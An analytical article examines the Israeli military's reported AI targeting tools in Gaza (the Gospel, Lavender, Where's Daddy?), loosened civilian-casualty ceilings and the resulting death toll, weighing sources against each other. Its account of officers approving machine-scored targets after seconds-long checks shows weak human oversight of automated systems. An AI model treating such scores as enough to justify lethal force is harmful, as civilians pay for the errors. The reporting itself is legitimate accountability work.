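# AI targeting tools, loosened rules and the civilian death toll in Gaza

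## The targeting tools and how officers reportedly used them

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military used software to help find people and buildings to bomb. Three tools have drawn most of the attention. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender reportedly scores Gaza's residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, though the military calls it a database. Where's Daddy? reportedly alerts officers when a marked person enters a given place, often the family home. All three are decision-support systems, which give information or recommendations to a person who decides, unlike autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves.

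Accounts differ on how much the person approving a target really decided. Intelligence officers have told journalists that in the first weeks of the war they approved names from Lavender after a check lasting seconds. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this and says that a trained analyst examines every target. There is also a wider disagreement about how many civilian deaths resulted from the speed of the software and how many from orders that, in the same weeks, widened the range of permitted targets and raised the number of civilians an officer could accept killing in one strike.

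### The opening of the war and the legal duties

On October 7, 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, stormed into southern Israel, killed up to 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. In the first seven weeks its forces fired nearly 30,000 munitions into the territory, more than in the next eight months combined, according to the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from combatants, counted more than 15,000 dead in the first two months. By February 2026 its count had passed 72,000.

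The military ran short of targets almost immediately. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an exchange that the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth first published. About two days after the bombing began, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that 1,500 targets had been hit from the air. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. By November 10, the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

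In earlier wars, officers worked through a "target bank", a database of hundreds of militants and places that analysts had already researched and vetted. In this war, the air force used up much of the bank within days, 11 officers and officials told Kingsley. Five officers said superiors then encouraged many officers to propose a set number of new targets each day.

Every attack on those targets had to comply with three duties in the law of armed conflict. One of these, distinction, requires attackers to strike only fighters and military objectives. A person counts as a fighter if he belongs to an organized armed group such as Hamas's military wing, and a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in hostilities. The military says in its published account of its data tools (IDF 2024) that it applies the same categories. The law presumes that a person is a civilian, so the attacker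 must establish that he is a lawful target.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders make this judgment with the information they have before a strike, as the IDF stressed in an April 2024 statement to The Guardian, and the result does not settle whether they judged lawfully. Feasible precautions are the practicable steps to verify a target and reduce harm to civilians. The law does not define "feasible" or "excessive" precisely, which leaves officers wide discretion. Software that helps identify people is most relevant to the principle of distinction and the duty to verify targets.

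### Where the accounts come from

Most public knowledge of how officers used the tools comes from two investigations by Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist and filmmaker, for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. In November 2023, Abraham drew on seven current and former intelligence sources to report on The Gospel, which one former officer called "a mass assassination factory". The Conversation and many other outlets repeated the phrase. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024, drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI first-hand to generate targets. It made both Lavender and Where's Daddy? public.

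All of these sources were anonymous. An anonymous officer can be a good witness to the instructions they received, what they saw on screen and how long a check took, but is a poor guide to how many other units worked that way. Journalists cannot draw a random sample of intelligence officers, and those who agree to talk may be unusually troubled by what they did or unusually proud of it. Outsiders also cannot inspect the software. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, concedes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems.

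In an independent investigation, Kingsley and several colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and reviewed dozens of military records. Their findings overlap with Abraham's on some points and qualify them on others.

The documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026, adds less independent confirmation than its number of witnesses suggests. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), explain that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and published some of the testimony almost immediately in their earlier articles. Some of the film's witnesses may therefore be the same people quoted in the 2023 and 2024 articles.

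The IDF responded on September 11, 2026 that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Three weeks later it issued a longer rebuttal. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports the military's objection that the film relies on uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence personnel. Describing the witnesses as junior personnel is hard to reconcile with the earlier doubt about whether they had served.

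The witnesses have practical reasons to stay hidden. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, the chief of staff promised to examine legal action against those involved in the film, and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, asked the army whether it had opened an investigation.

### The Gospel

The Gospel recommends buildings and other physical sites as targets. According to The Jerusalem Post, summarizing reporting by The Washington Post, its algorithms process intercepted communications, satellite footage and social media material to produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. RUSI, citing press accounts, adds that the output includes an estimate of likely civilian casualties. Media reports group the recommendations into military sites, underground targets such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets",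 which are high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources said the military struck power targets largely to put pressure on the population.

The military and its critics largely agree on the sequence of steps. The IDF describes a tool, in operational use since 2021, that combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to examine more closely. It says the analyst then examines the basis for the suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona research institute on the Mediterranean, likewise places The Gospel and Lavender at the stage where analysts assemble target profiles. The two sides disagree about how carefully the analyst reviews each suggestion. Media sources said the analyst only confirmed the machine's output before it went to the commander, while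 the military insists that each suggestion is thoroughly examined.

The military's wording has also changed. In November 2023 it acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in a statement quoted in a magazine article in the AI Incident Database. It later denied that the tools select or generate targets on their own. The two statements are consistent if "produce" meant "help analysts to produce", but the earlier one is closer to what the officers described.

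### Lavender

Lavender is used to target people. Before this war, according to Abraham's sources, only a senior operative could become a "human target" whom the air force might kill at home. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man held a senior position, find his address and phone, and establish when he was in. Analysts could do that by hand for a few dozen names. After October 7 commanders extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, including junior operatives, the low-ranking or suspected members whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked, so the list had to hold tens of thousands of names.

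The fullest public explanation of the technique comes from a February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch, which analyzed the lecture in September 2024, believes the tool is either Lavender or a system built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabeled learning.

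An ordinary classifier trains on labeled examples of both kinds it must tell apart, as a spam filter trains on messages marked as spam and messages marked as genuine. In positive-unlabeled learning, developers have labeled examples of only one kind. Here these positives are people whom Israeli intelligence already links to a militant group. Everyone else in Gaza is unlabeled, mostly civilians with an unknown number of militants among them. The algorithm finds characteristics that are common among the positives and rarer in the general population, then rates each unlabeled person by resemblance to the positives. A high score means that a person's data resemble those of known militants, but it is not evidence of anything the person has done. Because the training data contain no confirmed civilians, developers cannot measure the rate of false alarms from those data alone, and someone has to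 check names by hand.

The officers told +972 Magazine that the data came from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and that the system gave almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100. The characteristics that raised a score are not public. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, gives examples for this type of "target machine", including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Many civilians in wartime Gaza would also change phones and addresses that often.

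People, not the algorithm, set the score above which someone became a target. The Unit 8200 lecturer said so publicly. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when no remaining name scored high enough, officers attacked at a lower threshold while superiors shouted for more targets. The most quoted number about Lavender depends on this threshold. Four of the six officers said that the system had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. B. called that figure a peak and said that it changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. It is therefore the number of people above the threshold at one time, not an estimate of Hamas's strength or a count of people whom Israel attacked. The military denies that a kill list existed.

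According to the officers, Lavender was an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when the army gave sweeping approval to adopt its lists, with no requirement to look at the raw intelligence behind a name. Before the approval, intelligence personnel had checked by hand a random sample of several hundred names selected by the system and found it right in 90 percent of cases.

At face value, a 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people means about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Uncertainty about what the checkers counted as correct weakens this figure more than the sample size does. Abraham reports the standard as affiliation with Hamas in one place and membership of its military wing in another. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry might meet the first standard but would not meet the second. With a sample of 300 names, chance alone would move the error rate by only three or four percentage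 points either way.

The test on the sample also covered one threshold, which officers later changed. Because civilians so heavily outnumber militants, even a small rise in the share of civilians wrongly marked adds thousands of errors. Some 3,700 errors amount to less than 0.2 percent of Gaza's civilians. If a lower threshold had raised that share to half a percent, the system would have wrongly marked more than 11,000 people.

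Once the lists were approved, the only remaining check on a junior operative's identity was whether the target was male. The officers reasoned that the armed wings have no women, so a woman's name had to be a mistake. B. described listening for a male or female voice, spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, and called this "zero added value as a human". The 20-second figure is one officer's account of one desk, but a check for sex cannot catch a civilian man listed by mistake, however long it takes. The expected civilian harm was still assessed before any strike.

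Civilian men ended up on the lists in several ways. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged people whose communication patterns resembled those of militants, including police, civil defense workers and militants' relatives. It also flagged residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. B. thought the most common mistake occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger.

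Another source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said its developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers as examples of operatives in the training data. An algorithm trained on such examples treats a civil servant's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy and raises the score of everyone who shares it. Reviewers who used the same loose definition would have counted those names as correct.

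Some of the officers still defended the system. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in the middle of a war, and accepted the margin of error that came with saving that time. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That argument has some force if the alternative is a grieving officer choosing names by instinct, but less if it is the slow cross-checking that the army had required in previous wars.

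### Where's Daddy?

To bomb a person on a target list, the military needed a location. Israel's surveillance systems could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a private house, and tracking programs, including Where's Daddy?, followed thousands of phones at once. When a marked person seemed to be at home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. The officers said they chose homes because a family house was easier to find automatically than a man on the move. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details.

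In the first two weeks, the sources said, officers entered several thousand people into the tracking systems: members of the Nukhba (Hamas's special forces), anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on October 7. Later they added everyone Lavender had marked, including some minors. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to add. One recalled adding about 1,200 names in one day without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had dropped.

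The tool carried over any mistake about who was using a phone. If Lavender had marked a man whose brother now had his phone, the tool sent the alert when the brother got home.

The testimony differs on how long this went on. One officer, E., told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior operatives lasted only for the first week or two. Another source said the great expansion of the tracking lists came a few weeks into the war, when ground brigades had entered Gaza, and blanket approval of Lavender reportedly came only after about two weeks. These accounts cannot all be true of the whole army, though each may well be accurate for the speaker's own unit.

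### The military's account and the variation between units

The military's denial has changed little since 2024. In April 2024 it told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must verify each target independently. The IDF's longer account, last updated on October 19, 2026, calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and states that a person's inclusion cannot be the sole ground for identifying him as a target. The military also argues that the tools make analysis more precise, and told The Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that they have if anything reduced collateral damage. It has published no figures that could be used to test that claim. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’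 film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that, in its October 2026 rebuttal of *NAZA*, the military again denied having let AI select targets.

Lavender could be a database and still score people, since a database can hold a score beside each name. Sixteen soldiers and officials described it to Kingsley as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. The claim that the military has no system for predicting who is a militant is much harder to accept, and the evidence against it does not depend on anonymous sources. Eight months before the war, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described such a system to an audience at Tel Aviv University. The lecturer said that it ranked people and used a threshold, and that the military had used it in Gaza in 2021. The lecturer did not call the tool Lavender, and also insisted that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

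The rest of the military's account mostly describes its rules, but Kingsley found indications that some officers skipped independent verification. At least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. In one common method, software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, it flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to check whether he was the wanted man. Some officers confirmed someone as a militant only after hearing him talk about his own involvement in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

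Several elite units also had more time to find small numbers of senior figures, while most units, especially those in infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to locate tens of thousands of low-ranking militants.

Abraham's officers described an army-wide rule, but Kingsley's larger group of witnesses said practice varied between units, and their account is better supported. Even so, people who worked in some units said a database entry replaced the verification that the law and the army's own procedures require. The number of strikes that began this way is unknown. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where officers used the tools, or how far they combined them with other intelligence.

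## The rules on whom to strike and how many civilians could be killed

At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, while Israeli troops were still fighting Hamas inside Israel, the military's leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The order also let them attack thousands of militants and military sites that had never been a priority in earlier wars in Gaza. Kingsley, who verified the order with officers familiar with it, found that it had no precedent in Israeli military history. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and feared an invasion by Hamas's allies in Lebanon.

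### Whom officers could strike

The new rules allowed strikes on every member of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as well as on lookouts, small ammunition stores, tunnel entrances, and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds.

Targeting low-ranking fighters did not in itself break the principle of distinction, as the IDF points out. A., an intelligence officer who criticized the policy to Abraham, agreed that the army could legitimately kill any Hamas soldier. It is less clear that money changers were lawful targets, because Kingsley describes some of them as civilians who provided financial services to militants, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities.

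The most dangerous change for civilians was that the army would now bomb low-ranking fighters at home. Abraham's sources said it had previously bombed only senior commanders at home, because such strikes often killed the whole family. Even strikes on senior commanders had once caused an outcry in Israel. In 2002 a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. The next year the air force used a quarter-ton bomb against a meeting of Hamas leaders, and they escaped.

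Strikes on homes were already common by 2014. +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, reports that 606 of those killed in the 2014 war, about a quarter of all civilian deaths, belonged to families whose homes Israel had bombed. But in this war the army used such strikes against men whose deaths would bring little military advantage. One officer called them "garbage targets". A. said a typical calculation was one Hamas member plus ten others in the house, usually women and children.

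The IDF denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says Hamas fights from residential buildings, hospitals and schools. Abraham's sources said Hamas did run tunnels under hospitals and place military assets near civilian buildings, but said the army also routinely bombed suspected militants in houses where no military activity took place. Hamas's use of civilian buildings therefore explains strikes on tunnels and rocket launchers better than strikes on men at home with their families.

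### The civilian-casualty ceiling

A civilian-casualty ceiling is the highest number of expected civilian deaths an officer may accept in one strike without higher approval. The Israeli military's term for this is a collateral damage degree. Each target file contains an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file showed five or fewer. Raising the ceiling therefore immediately allowed strikes on many targets already on file.

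Israeli protocols have four levels: zero, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20 civilian deaths. Kingsley's account gives the following sequence.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Before the war | Many strikes went ahead only if officers expected no civilian deaths; the limit was sometimes five and rarely 10 or more |
| October 7, 2023 | Up to 20 becomes the standard |
| October 8 | Strikes may together endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
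| October 10 | The leadership removes the daily limit |
| November 5 | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes that endanger more than 10, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Military officials described the daily limit as a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told Kingsley that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill. Gaza's authorities later reported some daily tolls above 500, though it is unclear how many of the dead were civilians or whether all had died on the same day.

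Abraham had published similar figures eight months before Kingsley. One of his sources said up to 20 civilians could be killed in a strike on a junior operative, and another said 15. B., the senior officer who described the 20-second checks, said the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, then rose again. He said the limit of five made it hard to attack, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. Kingsley reports no such drop in October. The written order is the best evidence that the formal limit was 20, and B. may have been describing instructions in his own operation room. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* described the Times investigation as confirming and deepening the earlier reporting.

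The size of the increase depends on the starting point. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, quotes Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, who put the accepted ratio in 2014 at one civilian for a high-level militant. Kingsley describes looser limits in earlier conflicts, and a source told +972 Magazine that the army had accepted dozens of deaths to kill a senior official. None of these accounts suggests that officers in earlier conflicts could routinely risk 20 civilians to kill a foot soldier.

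The army accepted far more civilian deaths when the target was a senior commander. Four officers told Kingsley that generals, and sometimes political leaders, occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. One such strike, on Jabalia refugee camp on October 31, targeted Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza. Airwars, a London-based monitor of civilian harm, counts 126 to 143 civilians killed in that strike, including 68 children. One of Abraham's sources said the army authorized the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, another commander, on October 17.

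Officers compare the limit of 20 civilians per strike with an estimate of how many the strike will kill. The actual number killed can be lower than the limit, or higher if the estimate is wrong. The death toll therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the limit by the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked at its peak, which would give 740,000 deaths, about a third of Gaza's population.

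A preset limit on civilian deaths is not a proportionality judgment, because that judgment depends on the military advantage expected from the particular attack. Three civilian deaths may be excessive if the target is a lookout, while a higher number may be lawful if the target is directing an offensive. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, a law journal article, warns against treating proportionality as a question an algorithm could settle.

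A ceiling on expected civilian deaths can still serve as a safeguard if it only determines who must approve a strike. In the American-led campaign against Islamic State, the ceiling for a low-level commander was typically zero, according to General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander. Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

The main question is therefore whether anyone in Israel weighed each strike below the ceiling. A. told Abraham that officers could accept 20 civilian deaths for any Hamas fighter without special permission, and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist." The IDF replies that its procedures require an individual assessment of every target and that it makes no categorical approvals. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports the view of Mimran and another Israeli academic,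 Gal Dahan, that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the software's recommendations in a "target room".

*How Israeli Lawyers Vet Bombing Targets*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy in December 2025, gives a fuller version of this defense through a law professor's account of a briefing by an Israeli military lawyer. According to the briefing, lawyers vet every target except when ground troops under attack need immediate air support, and they report only to other lawyers, so commanders cannot pressure them. The professor concedes that a local commander could falsely claim urgency and would probably escape notice unless he did it often.

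The briefing describes the procedure but gives no evidence of how it worked in October 2023. The military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, so lawyers who vetted all of them would have had to clear more than 400 a day. They would also have had to rely on the estimate of civilian deaths in each file.

### Estimating who was inside

For the most careful estimates, officers hacked the target's phone to hear who was near him, or traced the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building before the war. Tracing could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers told Kingsley that officers often had no time for this, especially with low-ranking targets.

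Instead they routinely used a statistical model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size, and used signals from cell towers to estimate how many phones were working in each. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its surroundings. In simplified form, the calculation was:

*estimated occupants = prewar residents × (phone use in the sector now ÷ phone use there before the war)*

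If half a neighborhood had left, a house with ten prewar residents was counted as holding five people. A source in Abraham's article, reprinted by Green Social Thought, said the method even produced fractions of people. A soldier quoted in the NZ Herald reprint described a related program with a traffic light, used for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings. The light was green when estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, which was enough to send the building to a commander for a decision.

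On November 16, 2023, Israel bombed a three-story house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City. The military told Kingsley that it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war, but dozens of relatives had since moved in, and 52 people were on the bottom two floors. At least 42 of them died, according to two surviving brothers.

Most of Zeitoun's residents had already fled. If a quarter of its phones had still been active, the formula would have given four people in the house. Even with every phone active, it would have given 16, the prewar figure, which it could exceed only if phone use in the whole sector had risen. Tracing individual phones might have done no better, since Gaza had lost phone reception several hours earlier. The military has not said what estimate it used. If the estimate was four, it would have been within a ceiling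 of 20, 10 or five, so a stricter ceiling alone would not have saved the family.

Some of the model's flaws consistently made buildings look emptier than they were. For example, it treated people as having left if their phones had no power or network. Errors also arose when families crowded into shared shelter, because the model spread people evenly across houses. It could get a sector's total roughly right while overcounting the people in empty houses and undercounting those in packed ones.

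The estimates also went out of date. Eight officers said hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after anyone had last checked his location. He was no longer there, and the strike killed two women. One of Abraham's sources described another seven-hour gap, from 8 p.m. to 3 a.m., during which the target moved out but two other families with children remained in the building.

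From November, senior officers in the American Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians, but little or nothing changed for several weeks.

The military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed in a strike, so it could hardly measure the error. Abraham's sources said that the army had dropped its usual post-strike checks for junior operatives to save time, and that it often did not know whether it had killed the target.

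The IDF says it uses various methods to make its assessments as accurate as possible in the circumstances. It did not answer Kingsley's questions about the model. In October 2023, Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha acknowledged that a phone-based system for monitoring the evacuation of northern Gaza was not perfect, but said it gave officers the information they needed to decide. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that the military's digital tools, including a phone-based monitor of this kind, used faulty data and inexact approximations.

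### Bombs and warnings

Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90 percent of the munitions Israel dropped in the first two weeks. Two senior Israeli officials told Kingsley that the air force used one-ton bombs to destroy whole office towers even when a smaller weapon could have killed the target. The military says it needed heavy bombs to reach tunnels, and the law professor gives tunnels as the main reason buildings were destroyed. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reported that some of these strikes aimed to trap commanders underground by collapsing parts of the tunnel network. An intelligence source admitted that Israel had bombed hostages by mistake.

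Many bombs were also unguided. Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only these "dumb" bombs on junior operatives marked by Lavender, to save expensive ones. As a result, it would not strike a junior target in a high-rise, but it would destroy a low building with everyone in it. By November the air force was also running short of the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. US intelligence estimated in December 2023 that about 45 percent of Israel's munitions in Gaza had been unguided. The IDF calls such bombs standard weaponry and says that aircraft systems calculate a precise release point and that a clear majority of its munitions were guided.

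Bomb guidance systems reduce the risk of hitting the wrong building but do little to protect people inside the intended target. The two attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, illustrate this. In August 2014, before bombing his home in central Gaza, the military telephoned two neighbors and then dropped a small projectile on the roof, a warning known as a roof knock. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar.

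On October 10, 2023, a jet struck the home of al-Najjar's siblings without warning while he was visiting. The Times identified the weapon as a guided one-ton bomb, based on a fin that the family said it had found in the rubble. The bomb destroyed all three stories and killed al-Najjar, 20 members of his extended family and at least one neighbor. The youngest victim was two months old. The military confirmed only that it had targeted a member of Islamic Jihad.

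Al-Najjar was senior enough to be a target under the older rules too, so the wider target list does not explain the difference. The army had changed the precautions it took and the number of deaths it would accept. His escape in 2014 also shows why a warning can be a disadvantage to the attacker, since he went on to command in a militia that joined the October 7 attack. Warnings suit strikes on weapons stores much better than attempts to kill a particular man, who can leave with everyone else.

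The leadership made roof knocks optional about seven hours after the Hamas attack began, and officers said the knocks then became rare. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that the practice was for "rounds" of fighting and not for war. The military says it warned civilians in other ways, with leaflets, evacuation orders, millions of messages and more than 25,000 live phone calls in the first weeks.

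### Power targets and the Dahiya doctrine

On October 11 the military announced that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it had bombed were power targets, the category of high-rises and public buildings. It had struck nine such targets in the 11-day war of May 2021.

Intelligence officers who had worked on such targets told +972 Magazine that the file usually contained an alleged link to Hamas or another militant group, such as an office on one floor. They saw the link as a pretext for bringing down the whole building so that frightened residents would pressure Hamas. The military says each target had a legitimate military purpose, though Tishler acknowledged attacking neighborhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". An office used for military purposes can be a lawful target, but pressure on civilians does not count as a military advantage in the proportionality judgment.

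The officers said that in earlier wars the army struck power targets only when they were empty. Evacuation took two or three hours, during which the army made phone calls, fired warning shots and used drone footage to confirm that people were leaving. After October 7, the army did not always evacuate buildings before striking them. On October 25, Israel bombed the 12-story Al-Taj building in Gaza City without warning, and residents said that about 120 people lay under the ruins.

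+972 Magazine assumed that Al-Taj was a power target, and the military did not respond to questions about specific attacks. Several of the officers were also describing the purpose of strikes in earlier wars. The military's figures show how heavily it struck power targets at the start of this war, but not how many people died in those buildings.

+972 Magazine traces power targets to the Dahiya doctrine, named after the Beirut suburb where Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had its headquarters. Israel flattened the suburb in 2006, and in 2008 Gadi Eizenkot, then head of Israel's Northern Command, promised to do the same to any village that fired on Israel. *The IDF's New Response Policy vis-à-vis Hizbollah*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, quotes him: "In our mind, these are not civilian villages but army bases". *Disproportionate Force* (Siboni, 2008) went beyond villages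 and urged attacks on Lebanon's economic interests and centers of civilian power.

Sources disagree on whether this ever became official doctrine. Byline Times (2024) cites a secret US diplomatic cable as evidence that Eizenkot described the plan as formally approved. Tira, an Israeli air force reservist involved in campaign planning, argued in 2016 that six campaigns since 1993 had followed patterns inconsistent with official doctrine. *The War Doctrine Israel Does Not Talk About* analyzes the same six campaigns and calls the pattern a second doctrine, "overt, but not officially written or institutionalized", which would mean the practice began before it was named.

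Sources also disagree about what the Dahiya doctrine means. The Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian organization, defines it as massive force and the deliberate targeting of civilians. Eizenkot described the villages as military bases. He thereby avoided admitting an attack on civilians, but erased the distinction the law requires between civilian and military targets.

Eizenkot sat in the war cabinet in late 2023. One intelligence source said the mass production of targets put the doctrine into practice, but Kingsley reports no order that cites it. The strikes on power targets closely resemble the doctrine, though it fits much less well with strikes on family homes, whose stated aim was to kill a particular man.

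### The results and the later tightening

Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed 15 or more people. In the decade since its founding, the most it had counted anywhere in the world over a similar length of time was little more than a fifth of that. The count is consistent with a standard limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike, but it doesn't show how many deaths officers expected before each one.

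Israel's bombing later slowed, from nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 to fewer than 2,500 a month from February through May 2024. Abraham's sources gave several reasons, including American pressure, the need to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah, and the fact that most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered up to 10 civilians, a higher limit than was usual before the war.

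The military told Kingsley that its methods had complied with the law throughout, and that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes. By December 2024, nobody had been charged over the air campaign, and the military was known to have dismissed two officers over it, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers they had mistaken for militants.

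## Testing how much the tools and the rules each explain

Civilian deaths from bombing equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per strike. The tools and the orders each affected both numbers. The Gospel and Lavender supplied targets faster, and the order of October 7 added thousands of people and places that officers could strike. The higher limit on civilian deaths and the lack of warnings raised the average killed per strike. So did Where's Daddy?, which alerted officers once a targeted man had joined his family, and the phone-based model, which undercounted people in crowded houses.

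### A worked example

The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate of real strikes. Suppose officers have a list of 100 marked men, each at home with ten civilians, and each bomb kills everyone inside. A. described such a household to Abraham as typical.

| Case | Strikes | Civilians killed | Militants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every name is right, ceiling of 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
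| One name in ten is wrong, ceiling of 20 | 100 | 1,010 | 90 |
| Every name is right, ceiling of five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every name is right, ceiling of 20, only 20 men found | 20 | 200 | 20 |

A 10 percent error rate adds only ten civilian deaths, those of the wrongly marked men, because a strike on the right man also kills ten civilians. But the ten mistaken strikes kill 110 civilians and no militants. Catching those ten mistakes would save all 110 people if nobody replaced the names, but only a net ten if officers moved on to ten real militants in similar homes. Abraham's sources described the second situation. C., one of the officers, said that after a canceled attack "you immediately move on to the next target".

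Lowering the ceiling to five makes the largest difference because it forbids every strike. Real households vary in size, so a ceiling of five would stop only some strikes. The ceiling also works only if officers count civilians correctly. If the phone-based model wrongly estimated that half of each neighborhood had left, officers would record five civilians in every house, approve all 100 strikes under the lower ceiling and kill 1,000 people.

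Nobody can divide the 1,000 deaths between the tools and the rules. Keeping the ceiling at five would have prevented all 1,000, and finding only 20 men would have prevented 800. These add up to 1,800, more than the total, because each death required both a target and permission to strike it.

### Three wars compared

Israel's earlier wars in Gaza allow a rough test. +972 Magazine collected the counts of targets struck, though sources differ on the 2014 count. The death tolls for 2014 and 2021 come from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, in *Key figures on the 2014 hostilities* and OCHA (2021). On November 10, 2023, the Israeli military announced that it had struck 15,000 targets, and Gaza's health ministry reported 11,078 dead (Al-Monitor, 2023).

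| War | Targets struck | Targets per day | Palestinians killed | Deaths per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (51 days) | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 | 2,251 | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| 2021 (11 days) | 1,500 | 136 | 256 | 0.17 |
| 2023 (first 35 days) | 15,000 | 429 | 11,078 | 0.74 |

Compared with the 2021 war, the number of targets per day roughly tripled and deaths per target more than quadrupled. Compared with the 2014 war, targets per day rose about fourfold and deaths per target only about twofold. Which factor matters more therefore depends on which earlier war is used for comparison.

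The 2014 figure is harder to use than the 2021 figure, which comes from a war with no ground invasion. In the 2014 war, Israel fired about 50,000 tank and artillery shells and carried out more than 6,000 airstrikes, according to the United Nations' *UN Gaza Inquiry finds credible allegations of war crimes*. Deaths from shelling make each air target in 2014 look deadlier than it was, so the real increase since then is probably more than twofold. The 2023 figure also includes deaths unrelated to the target lists, because by November 10, 2023, Israeli troops were fighting inside Gaza and Israel was bombarding it from land, sea and air.

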